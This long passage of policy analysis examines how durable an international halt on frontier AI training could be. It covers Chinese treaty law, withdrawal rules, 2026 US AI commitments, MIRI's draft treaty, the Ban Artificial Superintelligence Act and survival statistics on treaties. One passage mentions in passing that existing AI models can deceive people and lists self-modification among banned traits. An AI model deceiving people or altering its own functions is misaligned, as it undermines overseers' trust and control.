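Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or end "treaties and important agreements" with other countries. The president then carries out its decision. The committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. It exercises many of the Congress's powers between sessions of the full legislature, which has nearly 3,000 members and normally meets once a year.

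The 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties defines which agreements need the committee's approval, including treaties on peace, borders and extradition, and any treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many others. Article 19 requires China to amend or leave a treaty by the same procedure it used to join.

The form of a halt would therefore matter in China, as it would in the United States. If the Standing Committee ratified the agreement, only the Standing Committee could lawfully end it. If the State Council approved it as a lesser agreement, the State Council could end it without a legislative vote. Ending a political commitment would need neither body's consent.

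China's constitution does not specify how treaties rank against statutes or whether courts must apply them directly. The rules vary by subject. In civil cases involving foreigners, for example, the Civil Procedure Law gives treaties priority over its own conflicting rules, except for provisions on which China has made a reservation. A halt would almost certainly need domestic rules in China too, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. The State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, a year before the Standing Committee approved the convention.

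The State Council can change its own regulations, so a halt that relied on them would be easier to loosen than one in a statute passed by the legislature. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 also requires that the application of treaties not harm China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. Officials could cite that provision to justify no longer enforcing the halt, without withdrawing from it.

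The Communist Party directs these institutions. Since 2018 the constitution's first article has described the Party's leadership as the defining feature of the Chinese system. The Foreign Relations Law places foreign affairs under the Party's "centralized and unified leadership" and has a central Party body make decisions and coordinate policy. The legislature and the State Council then act in their legal roles. The Party's leaders would almost certainly decide whether to leave an agreement as important as a halt, and the Standing Committee would vote afterward.

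The Standing Committee has formally ended a major commitment before. China's 1950 alliance with the Soviet Union had a thirty-year term and would renew automatically unless one side gave notice a year before it expired. On 3 April 1979, eight days before that deadline, the Standing Committee decided not to extend the treaty, and the foreign minister informed the Soviet ambassador the same day. China had just fought a war with Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The committee followed the legal form, but there is no public sign that it made the decision independently of the Party's leaders.

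The test ban treaty is a more ambiguous case. China signed it in 1996, and since about 2000 its officials have said that it is before the National People's Congress for ratification, but the legislature has still not approved it. Outside analysts usually attribute the delay to the leadership's unwillingness to ratify before the United States does, rather than to opposition among legislators.

Neither case shows the Standing Committee restraining the leadership. China would not necessarily leave a halt sooner than other countries, because a Party leadership that wanted the agreement could keep it for decades without having to win a contested election. But the legal procedure would give other governments little protection if the leadership changed its mind. Early warning from inspectors or a long notice period would probably protect them better than Article 19.

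### How many constitutions require approval

Helfer, using data from the Comparative Constitutions Project, reported in 2019 that 43 of 190 written constitutions had provisions on leaving treaties. Of those, 39 required the legislature to approve exit from at least some treaties. The constitutions of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Guatemala and Syria appeared to let the executive withdraw on its own, and Chile's required the president only to consult the legislature. About a dozen countries had set rules in statutes or administrative regulations instead. The remaining 140 or so had no written rule, and in most of them only the executive had ever withdrawn from treaties.

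A different dataset gives a somewhat higher figure. *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, a survey by Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Mila Versteeg, covers 101 countries from 1815 to 2013 and includes ordinary legislation as well as constitutions. In a passage Helfer quotes, they find that the executive could withdraw from treaties on its own in 72 per cent of the countries, down from a peak of 89 per cent in the 1970s. So more than a quarter limited unilateral exit by 2013, compared with about a tenth in the 1970s.

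In theory, a country that needs its legislature's permission to leave a treaty makes a more credible promise. Cope and colleagues studied 108 countries and found little evidence that countries generally choose their treaty rules for this reason. Legal tradition and colonial history explained most of the differences in those rules. A rule adopted for other reasons could still make a promise more durable, but they did not test this.

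These figures count only rules, but legislatures often approve withdrawals when asked. In 2011 Bolivia's legislature approved the government's plan to leave a UN drug convention, and in 2017 Ecuador's and Romania's approved ending investment treaties. Practice can also differ from the written rules. Helfer expects the executive to control withdrawal in authoritarian states whatever the constitution requires, but he also finds that executives in democracies often withdraw from treaties without the legislature's approval, even where joining required it. Zuccari (2026) examined the constitutions of all 54 African countries and found that governments' procedures for leaving treaties did not always match international law and practice.

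## The legal form of AI commitments and proposals in 2026

The AI commitments that the United States made in 2026 are not treaties, so the rules on leaving treaties hardly matter for them. A president could end most of them in a day. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would be harder to undo, and so would the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill now in Congress.

| Commitment or proposal | Legal form in the United States | Who could end it | How fast |
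|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord with six companies | Voluntary pledge | The president or any of the companies | At once |
| Order on sharing models before release | Executive order | The president | At once |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Political commitment | Either government | At once |
| Trump-Xi understanding on military decisions | Oral political commitment | Either government | At once |
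| Council of Europe convention on AI | Treaty the United States has signed | The president | At once after signature alone; about three months for a full party |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Treaty or executive agreement, if adopted | The president, unless Congress or the Senate has restricted withdrawal | 12 months |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Statute, if enacted | Congress | As soon as it can pass a repeal, though a president could stop enforcement at once |

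### Pledges and understandings

Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, and a company could leave it without breaking the law. A public promise may still have some legal effect, since the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. But none of the agreed measures caps training, so a company could keep all its promises and still build a larger model.

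In June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A president can revoke an executive order by signing another, as Trump did with Joe Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The government has also used older statutes against a particular model. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable, and LawAI, a legal research group, criticised the department for relying on powers that were not designed for frontier AI and might not stand up in court. Unlike the accord, export controls bind companies, but the department that imposes them can usually lift them without asking Congress.

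The commitments between the United States and China are no firmer. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Either side can stop taking part. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan, and it could suspend the AI dialogue too.

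In November 2026 Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding about human control of military decisions, but no written statement records it. Two years earlier, Biden and Xi had agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published this in its account of the meeting. An oral promise can bind a state under international law. In 1933 an international court held Norway to what its foreign minister had told a Danish diplomat about Greenland, but the minister had written down what he said. A later American president could deny that Trump had promised anything definite, and China would have no text to quote in reply.

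The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it under Biden. The convention is a treaty, but it would do little for a halt. It requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on capability or training compute. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to their national security work. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and a party can leave on about three months' notice. A country that has only signed is not bound by the convention's terms, and its president can disown the signature by letter, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

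### Leaving the draft agreement

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty in 2023 whose main provision was a global cap on training compute. They left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much more detailed. Its fifteen articles, which MIRI's *Summary* covers in turn, set up two bodies. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect data centres and monitor training.

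The fullest wording of the exit clause is in *Article XV* of a closely related draft treaty, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues superintelligence would wipe out humanity. The treaty would have unlimited duration, so no government would have to renew it. A party could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had the same test, and President George W. Bush's announcement that it had been met was enough for the United States to withdraw. The INF Treaty also had unlimited duration, but it ended after 31 years.

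The draft requires more of a departing country than those treaties do. During the 12 months, the country would have to help inspectors certify that it could not develop dangerous AI after its exit. It would have to transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to approved control outside its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, according to MIRI.

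The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why someone might want such a clause. It lets a member leave on three months' notice without first giving up its equipment. North Korea announced its exit in January 2003, kept its reactor and its plutonium, and tested a bomb in October 2006. If an American president gave notice under the AI draft in January 2029 and the clause worked, the United States would be out of the treaty by January 2030 but have no large clusters left to train on.

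The clause probably would not work against a president who wanted to resume training. The officials responsible for dismantling the data centres would take orders from that president. Most of the chips would belong to private companies, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, so Congress would probably have to find a very large sum within the year. If Congress refused, the United States would be in breach but would still have the chips.

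Even after a country leaves, the draft allows "protective actions" against it if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These begin with trade restrictions and visa bans and extend, as a last resort, to targeted cyber or military attacks. The threat might deter a small state, but an American president might well doubt that China would bomb data centres in Virginia, since the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

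### Changing the draft agreement from within

Two governments could also loosen the draft agreement without leaving it. Fundamental changes need an amendment, which the Executive Council must approve by consensus. But the Coalition Technical Body may update most definitions and methods, including the training thresholds, unless a council member vetoes the change. In an emergency, its director-general can change key thresholds for up to thirty days without the council's approval. A conference would review the whole agreement every three years.

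MIRI expects the technical body to update the thresholds as the field advances, which would mostly mean lowering them as algorithms improve. But if a new American president and a new Chinese leader both wanted larger models, they could let the body raise the thresholds by the same procedure, without requiring a vote in the Senate or China's Standing Committee.

Lowering the ceiling would raise a separate problem in American courts. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, made further decisions after the United States ratified it. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that these later decisions were international political commitments, not law that American courts could enforce. If the technical body cut the ceiling from $10^{24}$ to $10^{23}$ operations, an American company could therefore argue that the old limit still applied until Congress or a federal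 agency adopted the new one.

The draft requires each member to refuse to permit training above the ceiling anywhere in its jurisdiction, and to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions and document compliance. In the United States, both duties would in practice require a statute. Training runs between the two thresholds would also need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and no existing American law gives Chinese officials that role. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more explicit, since it requires its members to enact criminal laws. Nothing in MIRI's summary requires a country to get its legislature's approval before joining or leaving. Unless negotiators added such a rule, an American president could try to join by executive agreement, and the next could give notice of withdrawal without asking Congress.

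MIRI imagines governments adopting the draft in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for such things as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. The dialogue and incident channel of 2026 resemble parts of this path. But every step before the last would be a political commitment, so a change of president could send the process back to the start.

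Some members of Congress have asked Trump to go further with China. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, urged Trump to work with Xi on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is much less than a halt. A group of seventeen senators has also called for an agreement with China. These appeals have no legal force, but they give a rough idea of support in Congress. A treaty needs 67 votes in a full Senate, nearly four times the size of that group, and a senator who favours talks may still vote against the resulting treaty.

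### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would start with American law. Sanders's Senate office announced their bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules and enforce the ban. Because the ban would be ordinary domestic law, it would remain in force even if a president withdrew from any treaty. It would also apply whether or not China stopped, and the sponsors' summaries describe no provision that would end it if another country built a superintelligence. Congress's 1992 limit on nuclear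 testing lapsed after India's tests because it was written to end if another country tested.

Only Congress could repeal the ban, but a president could narrow it by interpretation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first outline, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their announcement when they introduced the bill three weeks later, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. The second performance test seems narrower. Under either test, somebody has to decide which domains count and how to measure performance in them. A president who wanted a model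 released could appoint a secretary who found that it fell short in enough domains.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Existing models can deceive people, so a strict department might find that the ban covers products on sale today, while a lenient one could treat the same behaviour as too minor to matter. Limits on compute leave officials less discretion, because an inspector can estimate how many operations a training run used.

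The ban applies to any "person or entity". American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. If the final definitions did not name federal agencies, a president could argue that the Defense Department was free to build a superintelligence.

#### The pause

The pause's compute limit is $10^{25}$ operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. That is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had already passed $10^{25}$ operations by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4.

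The pause is the easiest part of the bill to undo, because it ends without a vote in Congress. It would last until the new department was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. A president who wanted training to resume could have the department write weak rules, which might take only several months, and then approve companies' plans quickly, while one who wanted the pause to continue could leave the department short of staff and never finish the rules.

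Sanders had tied an earlier pause to an act of Congress instead. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of new data centres "until legislation is enacted" to protect the public from AI. Opponents would then need 60 votes in the Senate to end the moratorium. If the September bill used the same wording, its pause would be about as durable as the permanent ban.

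Any rules that replaced the pause would be easier to change than the statute. The department could rewrite them after taking public comment. If it adopted strict rules late in one presidency, the next president and Congress could cancel them under the Congressional Review Act, which lets both houses overturn a recent regulation by simple majority, without a filibuster in the Senate.

#### The department and the penalties

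Companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and its approval to deploy them. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A president could not abolish the department without Congress but could dismiss its secretary at any time and try to shrink its workforce. In July 2025, for example, the Supreme Court let the Trump administration dismiss nearly 1,400 employees of the Department of Education, which still existed in law, while a lawsuit over the cuts continued.

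Company decision-makers and other people who recklessly violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. A company could also be forced to dissolve and lose its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

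A later president could cancel much of this for past offences. Presidents can pardon federal crimes, and in March 2025 Trump pardoned a company, the operator of the BitMEX cryptocurrency exchange. A pardon cannot authorise future crimes, but an executive who expected to be pardoned might break the law anyway. Pardons do not cover purely civil penalties, so a president would have to waive those by other means, as the attorney general tried to do for the companies that served TikTok. If courts had already dissolved a company, that would be much harder to reverse, since its researchers would have found other jobs and its assets would have new owners.

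#### The international provisions

The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence through agreements, coordination with allies and tools such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on this. A president could disregard these provisions more easily than any others in the bill, because courts have long accepted that the president conducts negotiations, and nobody could sue over a failure to reach an agreement. An unwilling president could, for example, send a junior official to a single meeting and claim to have complied.

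That weakness matters for the ban itself. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. After that, American companies could argue that the law was holding back the United States without making anyone safer, and each new Chinese model would strengthen their case for repeal. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement, but replied that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take. This is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it does not address a Chinese lead.

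### The bill's prospects after the November elections

Both versions of the bill are still in committee. In September, Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. If so, from January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends, but Sanders intends to reintroduce it when the new one convenes, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

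Even with a Democratic majority, the bill would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and then Trump's signature. At the United Nations in September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He would almost certainly veto a ban. Overriding the veto would take two thirds of both houses, including many Republicans.

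Not all critics of the AI companies support the bill, either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up other AI oversight bills. LawAI has analysed another broad proposal on frontier AI, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In November, voters approved about 33 local measures restricting data centres, but Landes notes that their main worries were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Those voters might not want a ban on training AI models.

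Supporters could try to put part of the bill, such as the pause, into the annual defence act, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Congress enacted the limit on leaving NATO that way. When Trump vetoed a defence act in December 2020, both houses overrode him within ten days. But the leaders of both parties would have to accept the addition, and a dispute over AI could deprive the act of the broad support that makes it hard to veto.

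The Act would be more likely to pass from January 2029, if a president who favours a ban takes office then. A Senate majority short of 60 votes could pass it by abolishing the filibuster for legislation. That would also remove the Act's best protection, because a later majority of the same size could repeal it once its party also held the presidency and the House.

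## What the cases share and what the statistics on durability show

The AI commitments of 2026 are too new to show how long they will last, so the evidence has to come from older commitments. The table compares the main cases, with years counted up to November 2026.

| Commitment | Legal form | Votes needed to make it | Who ended it, or could | Years in force | What undid or sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
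| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | None | The president | 2 | A new president opposed it, and sanctions relief needed constant renewal |
| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement | None | The president, twice | 4, then 5 | Changes of president |
| Taiwan, ABM and INF treaties | Senate-approved treaties | Two thirds of the Senate | The president | 25, 30 and 31 | New foreign or defence policy |
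| UN climate convention | Senate-approved treaty | Two thirds of the Senate | The president | 33 when the exit takes effect | It demanded little, until a president objected to it anyway |
| Open Skies | Senate-approved treaty, later a notice statute | Two thirds of the Senate | The president | Almost 19 | The president ignored the statute |
| NATO | Senate-approved treaty, later a statute against leaving | Two thirds of the Senate | The president, with Congress or two thirds of the Senate | 77 so far | Broad support in both parties |
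| US chemical weapons ban | Senate-approved treaty and criminal statute | Two thirds of the Senate, then a majority of each house | The president (treaty), Congress (statute) | 29 so far | Low military value and industry support |
| US nuclear test moratorium | Statute, then voluntary policy | A majority of each house | The president | 34 so far | Other ways to maintain weapons, fear of rivals' tests, slow restart |
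| TikTok ban | Statute | A majority of each house | Congress, though the president suspended it | Almost 2, never enforced | Only the attorney general could enforce it |
| Prohibition | Constitutional amendment | Two thirds of each house, three quarters of the states | The same majorities | Almost 14 | It banned a popular product |
| Palau's nuclear clauses | Constitution | A majority of voters | Voters, by amendment | Almost 12 before the exemption | An American offer and a weak amending clause |
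| Austria's nuclear power ban | Statute, later a constitutional act | A majority, later two thirds | Two thirds of the lower house | Almost 48 so far | Public agreement after Chernobyl |
| New Zealand's nuclear ban | Statute | A majority of one chamber | The same majority | 39 so far | Public support |
| South Africa's ICC membership | Treaty approved by Parliament | A majority of each house | Parliament | 24 so far | A court stopped ministers from leaving |

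### Patterns and exceptions

The longest-lasting bans were mostly on things that few powerful people wanted, such as nerve gas or reactors in New Zealand, while Prohibition and the TikTok law banned popular products. The ABM Treaty is a partial exception, since it lasted 19 years after Ronald Reagan announced in 1983 that he wanted missile defences. But working defences were still far off, so obeying the treaty meant giving up less than it seemed to. A halt on frontier AI, by contrast, would restrict companies that already know how to build larger models.

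American presidents acting alone have ended, or given notice to end, seven of these commitments. The table only weakly supports the idea that a commitment lasts longer when more people must agree to end it. Prohibition had the highest threshold for repeal of any American case and lasted less than 14 years, while New Zealand's ban has one of the lowest and has lasted 39. The best evidence that thresholds matter comes from within individual cases. In Palau and South Africa, a legal rule visibly stopped a government that wanted to act.

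Party politics explains the quick reversals better than the slow ones. A Republican president abandoned the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement soon after a Democratic president had agreed to them. But Republican presidents signed the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties and the climate convention, and later Republican presidents ended the three treaties and gave notice of leaving the convention. A party that supports a halt at the start may therefore oppose it thirty years later.

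These cases cannot show how often commitments fail, because they are known mainly for being attacked or defended. Thousands of other agreements have continued without anyone trying to leave them, so estimating the risk requires larger samples.

### Nyarko's comparison of treaties and executive agreements

American scholars have long disagreed about whether treaties are more reliable than agreements approved by both houses of Congress. The law professor Oona Hathaway argued in 2008 that treaties are less reliable, because presidents can leave them more easily and Congress may never pass the implementing legislation. The political scientist Lisa Martin argued that treaties are more reliable, because winning two thirds of the Senate takes so much effort that only a president who means to keep the promise will try. In her view, other governments can therefore treat the choice of a treaty as a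 sign of commitment.

Julian Nyarko, a legal scholar, ran a large statistical test of these claims in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2019). He followed 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012, using the State Department's yearly list of agreements it considers in force and a companion guide that records which ones have dropped off. He counted an agreement as a treaty if it had a Senate document number, which about 5 per cent did. By 2012, a fifth of the agreements had dropped off the list, after an average of 7.3 years.

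He analysed the data with a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. An agreement "dies" when it leaves the list. One that is still there at the end counts as having lasted at least that long. His main model, the Cox proportional hazards model, has the form

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i}$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the risk that agreement $i$ ends at age $t$, given that it has lasted until then. The baseline risk at that age, $h_0(t)$, is the same for every agreement. If $x_i$ is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, then $e^{\beta}$ is the ratio of a treaty's risk to an executive agreement's.

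Treaties might last longer only because of their subject or the countries involved, so Nyarko added controls in stages. He accounted for the president who signed the agreement, its subject (in 38 categories) and the partner country. He then added either the share of Senate seats held by the president's party and whether the parties divided control of government, or a score for how easily the president could pass legislation. Treaties lasted significantly longer in every version, and a second statistical model gave the same result.

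To show the size of the gap, he estimated the chance that a typical agreement, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Reagan, would have broken down by 2012. The working paper gives 0.15 for a treaty and 0.5 for an executive agreement. These figures appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over time, rather than probabilities. A cumulative hazard $H$ corresponds to a probability of $1-e^{-H}$, which would make the chances 14 and 39 per cent. The paper gives almost the same numbers, 0.14 and 0.4, based on its survival curves. On these figures, the executive agreement was still nearly three times as likely to end.

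Nyarko's short summary of the article describes this as a gap between treaties and congressional-executive agreements, although his data do not separate the latter from sole executive agreements. Older counts put sole executive agreements at only 5 or 6 per cent of the total, and the gap remained when he discarded up to a tenth of the agreements, starting with the shortest-lived. But most congressional-executive agreements rest on authority that Congress gave in advance, sometimes many years earlier. Hathaway found only a "small handful" that Congress had approved after the negotiations. A halt that went to both houses for approval would be one of these rare cases, so Nyarko's results are a poor guide to how long it would last.

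Nyarko also tested Martin's explanation. If seeking a difficult approval shows commitment, the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be widest when the president has little support in the Senate. He found that a treaty's risk of ending was about 27 per cent of an executive agreement's when support was low and 31 per cent when it was high. The difference is small, and he calls the evidence preliminary.

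### Why the gap may be misleading

Some agreements end because they have served their purpose. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant an agreement to last. Between 1956 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan made four short agreements on surplus farm goods, changing the products and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count each ending as a failure, although the cooperation continued.

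Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 international agreements, 76 of which include the United States. In those 76, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with subjects where conditions were hard to predict. Nyarko's controls for subject and country probably remove part of this problem, since they mostly compare farm agreements with other farm agreements. They cannot remove all of it, because two agreements on the same subject can be meant to last for different lengths of time.

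She also argues that a permanent promise is not necessarily a serious one. The 1962 coffee agreement had a fixed term, but it made importing countries police export quotas. The convention against racial discrimination has no end date, yet she argues that it required much less change from the United States. A halt would demand a lot, so long-lived treaties that demand little are weak evidence about how long one would last.

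Another limitation of the State Department's list, according to Swaine's *Samsons or Methuselahs?* (2019), is that it does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the other country may have left, or both may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Agreements that nobody obeys can also stay on the list. If the United States remained in a halt but stopped inspecting data centres, Nyarko's method would count the halt as a success.

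The hardest problem is selection in which agreements go to the Senate. Suppose that legal form has no effect, and that within thirty years 10 per cent of popular agreements end and 50 per cent of contested ones do. If presidents send the popular agreements to the Senate and make the contested ones as executive agreements, executive agreements will end five times as often as treaties. Nyarko's controls measure the strength of the president's party, not support for a particular agreement.

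There is good evidence that presidents and senators sort agreements this way. In *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*, Margaret Taylor, a lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee during those years, describes how the committee chose which treaties to advance. Shortly before she arrived, a convention on the rights of disabled people fell six votes short in the Senate, with 61, after home-schooling activists campaigned against it. The committee then concentrated on treaties that could pass unanimously, such as those on fisheries, extradition and maritime boundaries, tried to keep campaigners from noticing them, and got seventeen through. The Iran deal and the Paris Agreement took other forms, partly because the Senate would have rejected them as treaties.

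Selection can also work the other way. Senators added difficult cases to the treaty group by insisting on treaties for some contested arms control agreements, including SALT II and the Moscow Treaty. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Nyarko's study therefore shows that treaties tend to last longer, but not that the Senate's approval is the reason. This may not matter much to other governments, because if 67 senators voted for a halt, that would be a good sign that it would last, whether the vote strengthened the halt or only revealed existing support.

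### How often countries leave treaties

Treaty exits are uncommon but happen steadily. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) collected 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onward, a country left a treaty about once every ten days. But the exits were concentrated in a few agreements. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member.

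He also compared the exits in each five-year period with all the ratifications up to that point. In ten of the twelve periods, exits came to between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent of ratifications. That suggests a given membership had a 0.1 to 0.3 per cent chance of ending in a typical year.

A halt would probably face a higher risk of withdrawal than the average treaty in Helfer's data. Many of those treaties ask little of their members, who therefore have no strong reason to leave. Some of the exits were also harmless. For instance, a country that ratifies a new labour convention may automatically leave the one it replaces. Helfer considers withdrawals from arms control treaties more consequential, especially when a great power leaves, but his rates count every exit equally.

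Older treaties had lost members more often. Of the 265 concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14 per cent had lost at least one member by the end of 2004. This may mean that treaties become outdated, as Helfer suggests, but members of these treaties had also had more than fifty years in which to leave. The figure alone does not show that the risk of withdrawal rises as a treaty ages.

### Laws that barely passed and constitutions that did not last

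The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided the selection problem for domestic laws by comparing US state policies that narrowly passed in referendums with ones that narrowly failed, a method called regression discontinuity design. His abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes a dataset of more than 800 such policies voted on since 1900. A proposal that gets 50.5 per cent of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.5 per cent, except that it becomes law. If the proposals that passed are more likely to be in force decades later, passage is probably the reason.

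He found that passing a policy raised its chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, almost 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, and almost 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed had since become law. He saw similar persistence in smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums abroad.

This is encouraging for a halt statute because it suggests that a law can last long after the political conditions that produced it have changed. However, Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist because people stop paying attention to them after the vote, and he found less persistence where interest was likely to grow. AI companies would keep paying attention to a ban on their main product. He also found signs that when politicians can adjust a policy by degrees, a weaker version often passes later.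 Congress could weaken a training ceiling in this way, by raising it without repealing the ban.

Whole constitutions have been much less durable than these policies. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton applied survival analysis to national constitutions since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). Half had ended by about age 19, and only about a fifth reached 50.

The study found that constitutions tended to last longer when they were fairly easy to amend, when more groups had helped to make them, and when they were more detailed. A country that can easily amend its constitution has less need to replace it. The study measured how long whole constitutions lasted, but a single provision can last for a shorter or longer time. Americans kept their constitution when they repealed Prohibition, and a country that replaces its constitution can copy an old ban into the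 new one.

### The odds of lasting thirty years

These estimates can be put on a common scale by asking what each would mean for a thirty-year halt. If a country has the same chance $p$ of leaving every year, the chance that it is still a member after $T$ years is

$$(1-p)^T$$

If a halt depends on one country, and that country has a 5 per cent risk of leaving each year, the halt has a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. If the halt needs both the United States and China, and each has an independent 1 per cent annual risk of leaving, the chance is 0.74 × 0.74, or about 55 per cent.

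| Annual risk of exit | Roughly the rate for | One indispensable party lasts 30 years | Two both last 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | A country's membership of a multilateral treaty (Helfer) | 94% | 89% |
| 0.5% | A typical American treaty (Nyarko) | 86% | 74% |
| 1% | Illustration only | 74% | 55% |
| 1.7% | A typical American executive agreement (Nyarko) | 60% | 36% |
| 3.6% | A national constitution (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton) | 33% | 11% |
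| 5% | Illustration only | 21% | 5% |

Small annual risks add up quickly. For two countries to have a 90 per cent chance of both staying in a halt for thirty years, each would have to keep its risk of leaving below about 0.18 per cent a year. That is lower than the rate for the typical treaty in Nyarko's study, and a halt would be much harder to keep than most treaties.

A constant exit risk of 5 per cent a year is equivalent to about a 19 per cent chance of exit in each four-year presidential term, and a risk of 1 per cent a year to about 4 per cent. The constant rate is a simplification. Exits cluster around changes of government, so the risk in a particular term would depend heavily on who had won the election.

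The risk could also change over time. It might fall as companies moved into other work and inspections became routine, or rise if better algorithms let a laboratory train a dangerous model on fewer chips, since each government would then find it harder to trust the others.

Nobody knows the right value of $p$ either, and using an average of the possible values can mislead. Suppose the true annual risk is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. The chance of lasting thirty years is then the average of 74 and 21 per cent, about 48 per cent. Using the average risk of 3 per cent gives 40 per cent.

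The two main parties' decisions to stay or leave would not be independent either. If the same events tended to make both leave at once, the chance that both stayed for thirty years could be higher than 55 per cent, though never above the 74 per cent for one party alone. But if each government's doubts made the other more likely to leave, each one's annual risk of leaving would rise.

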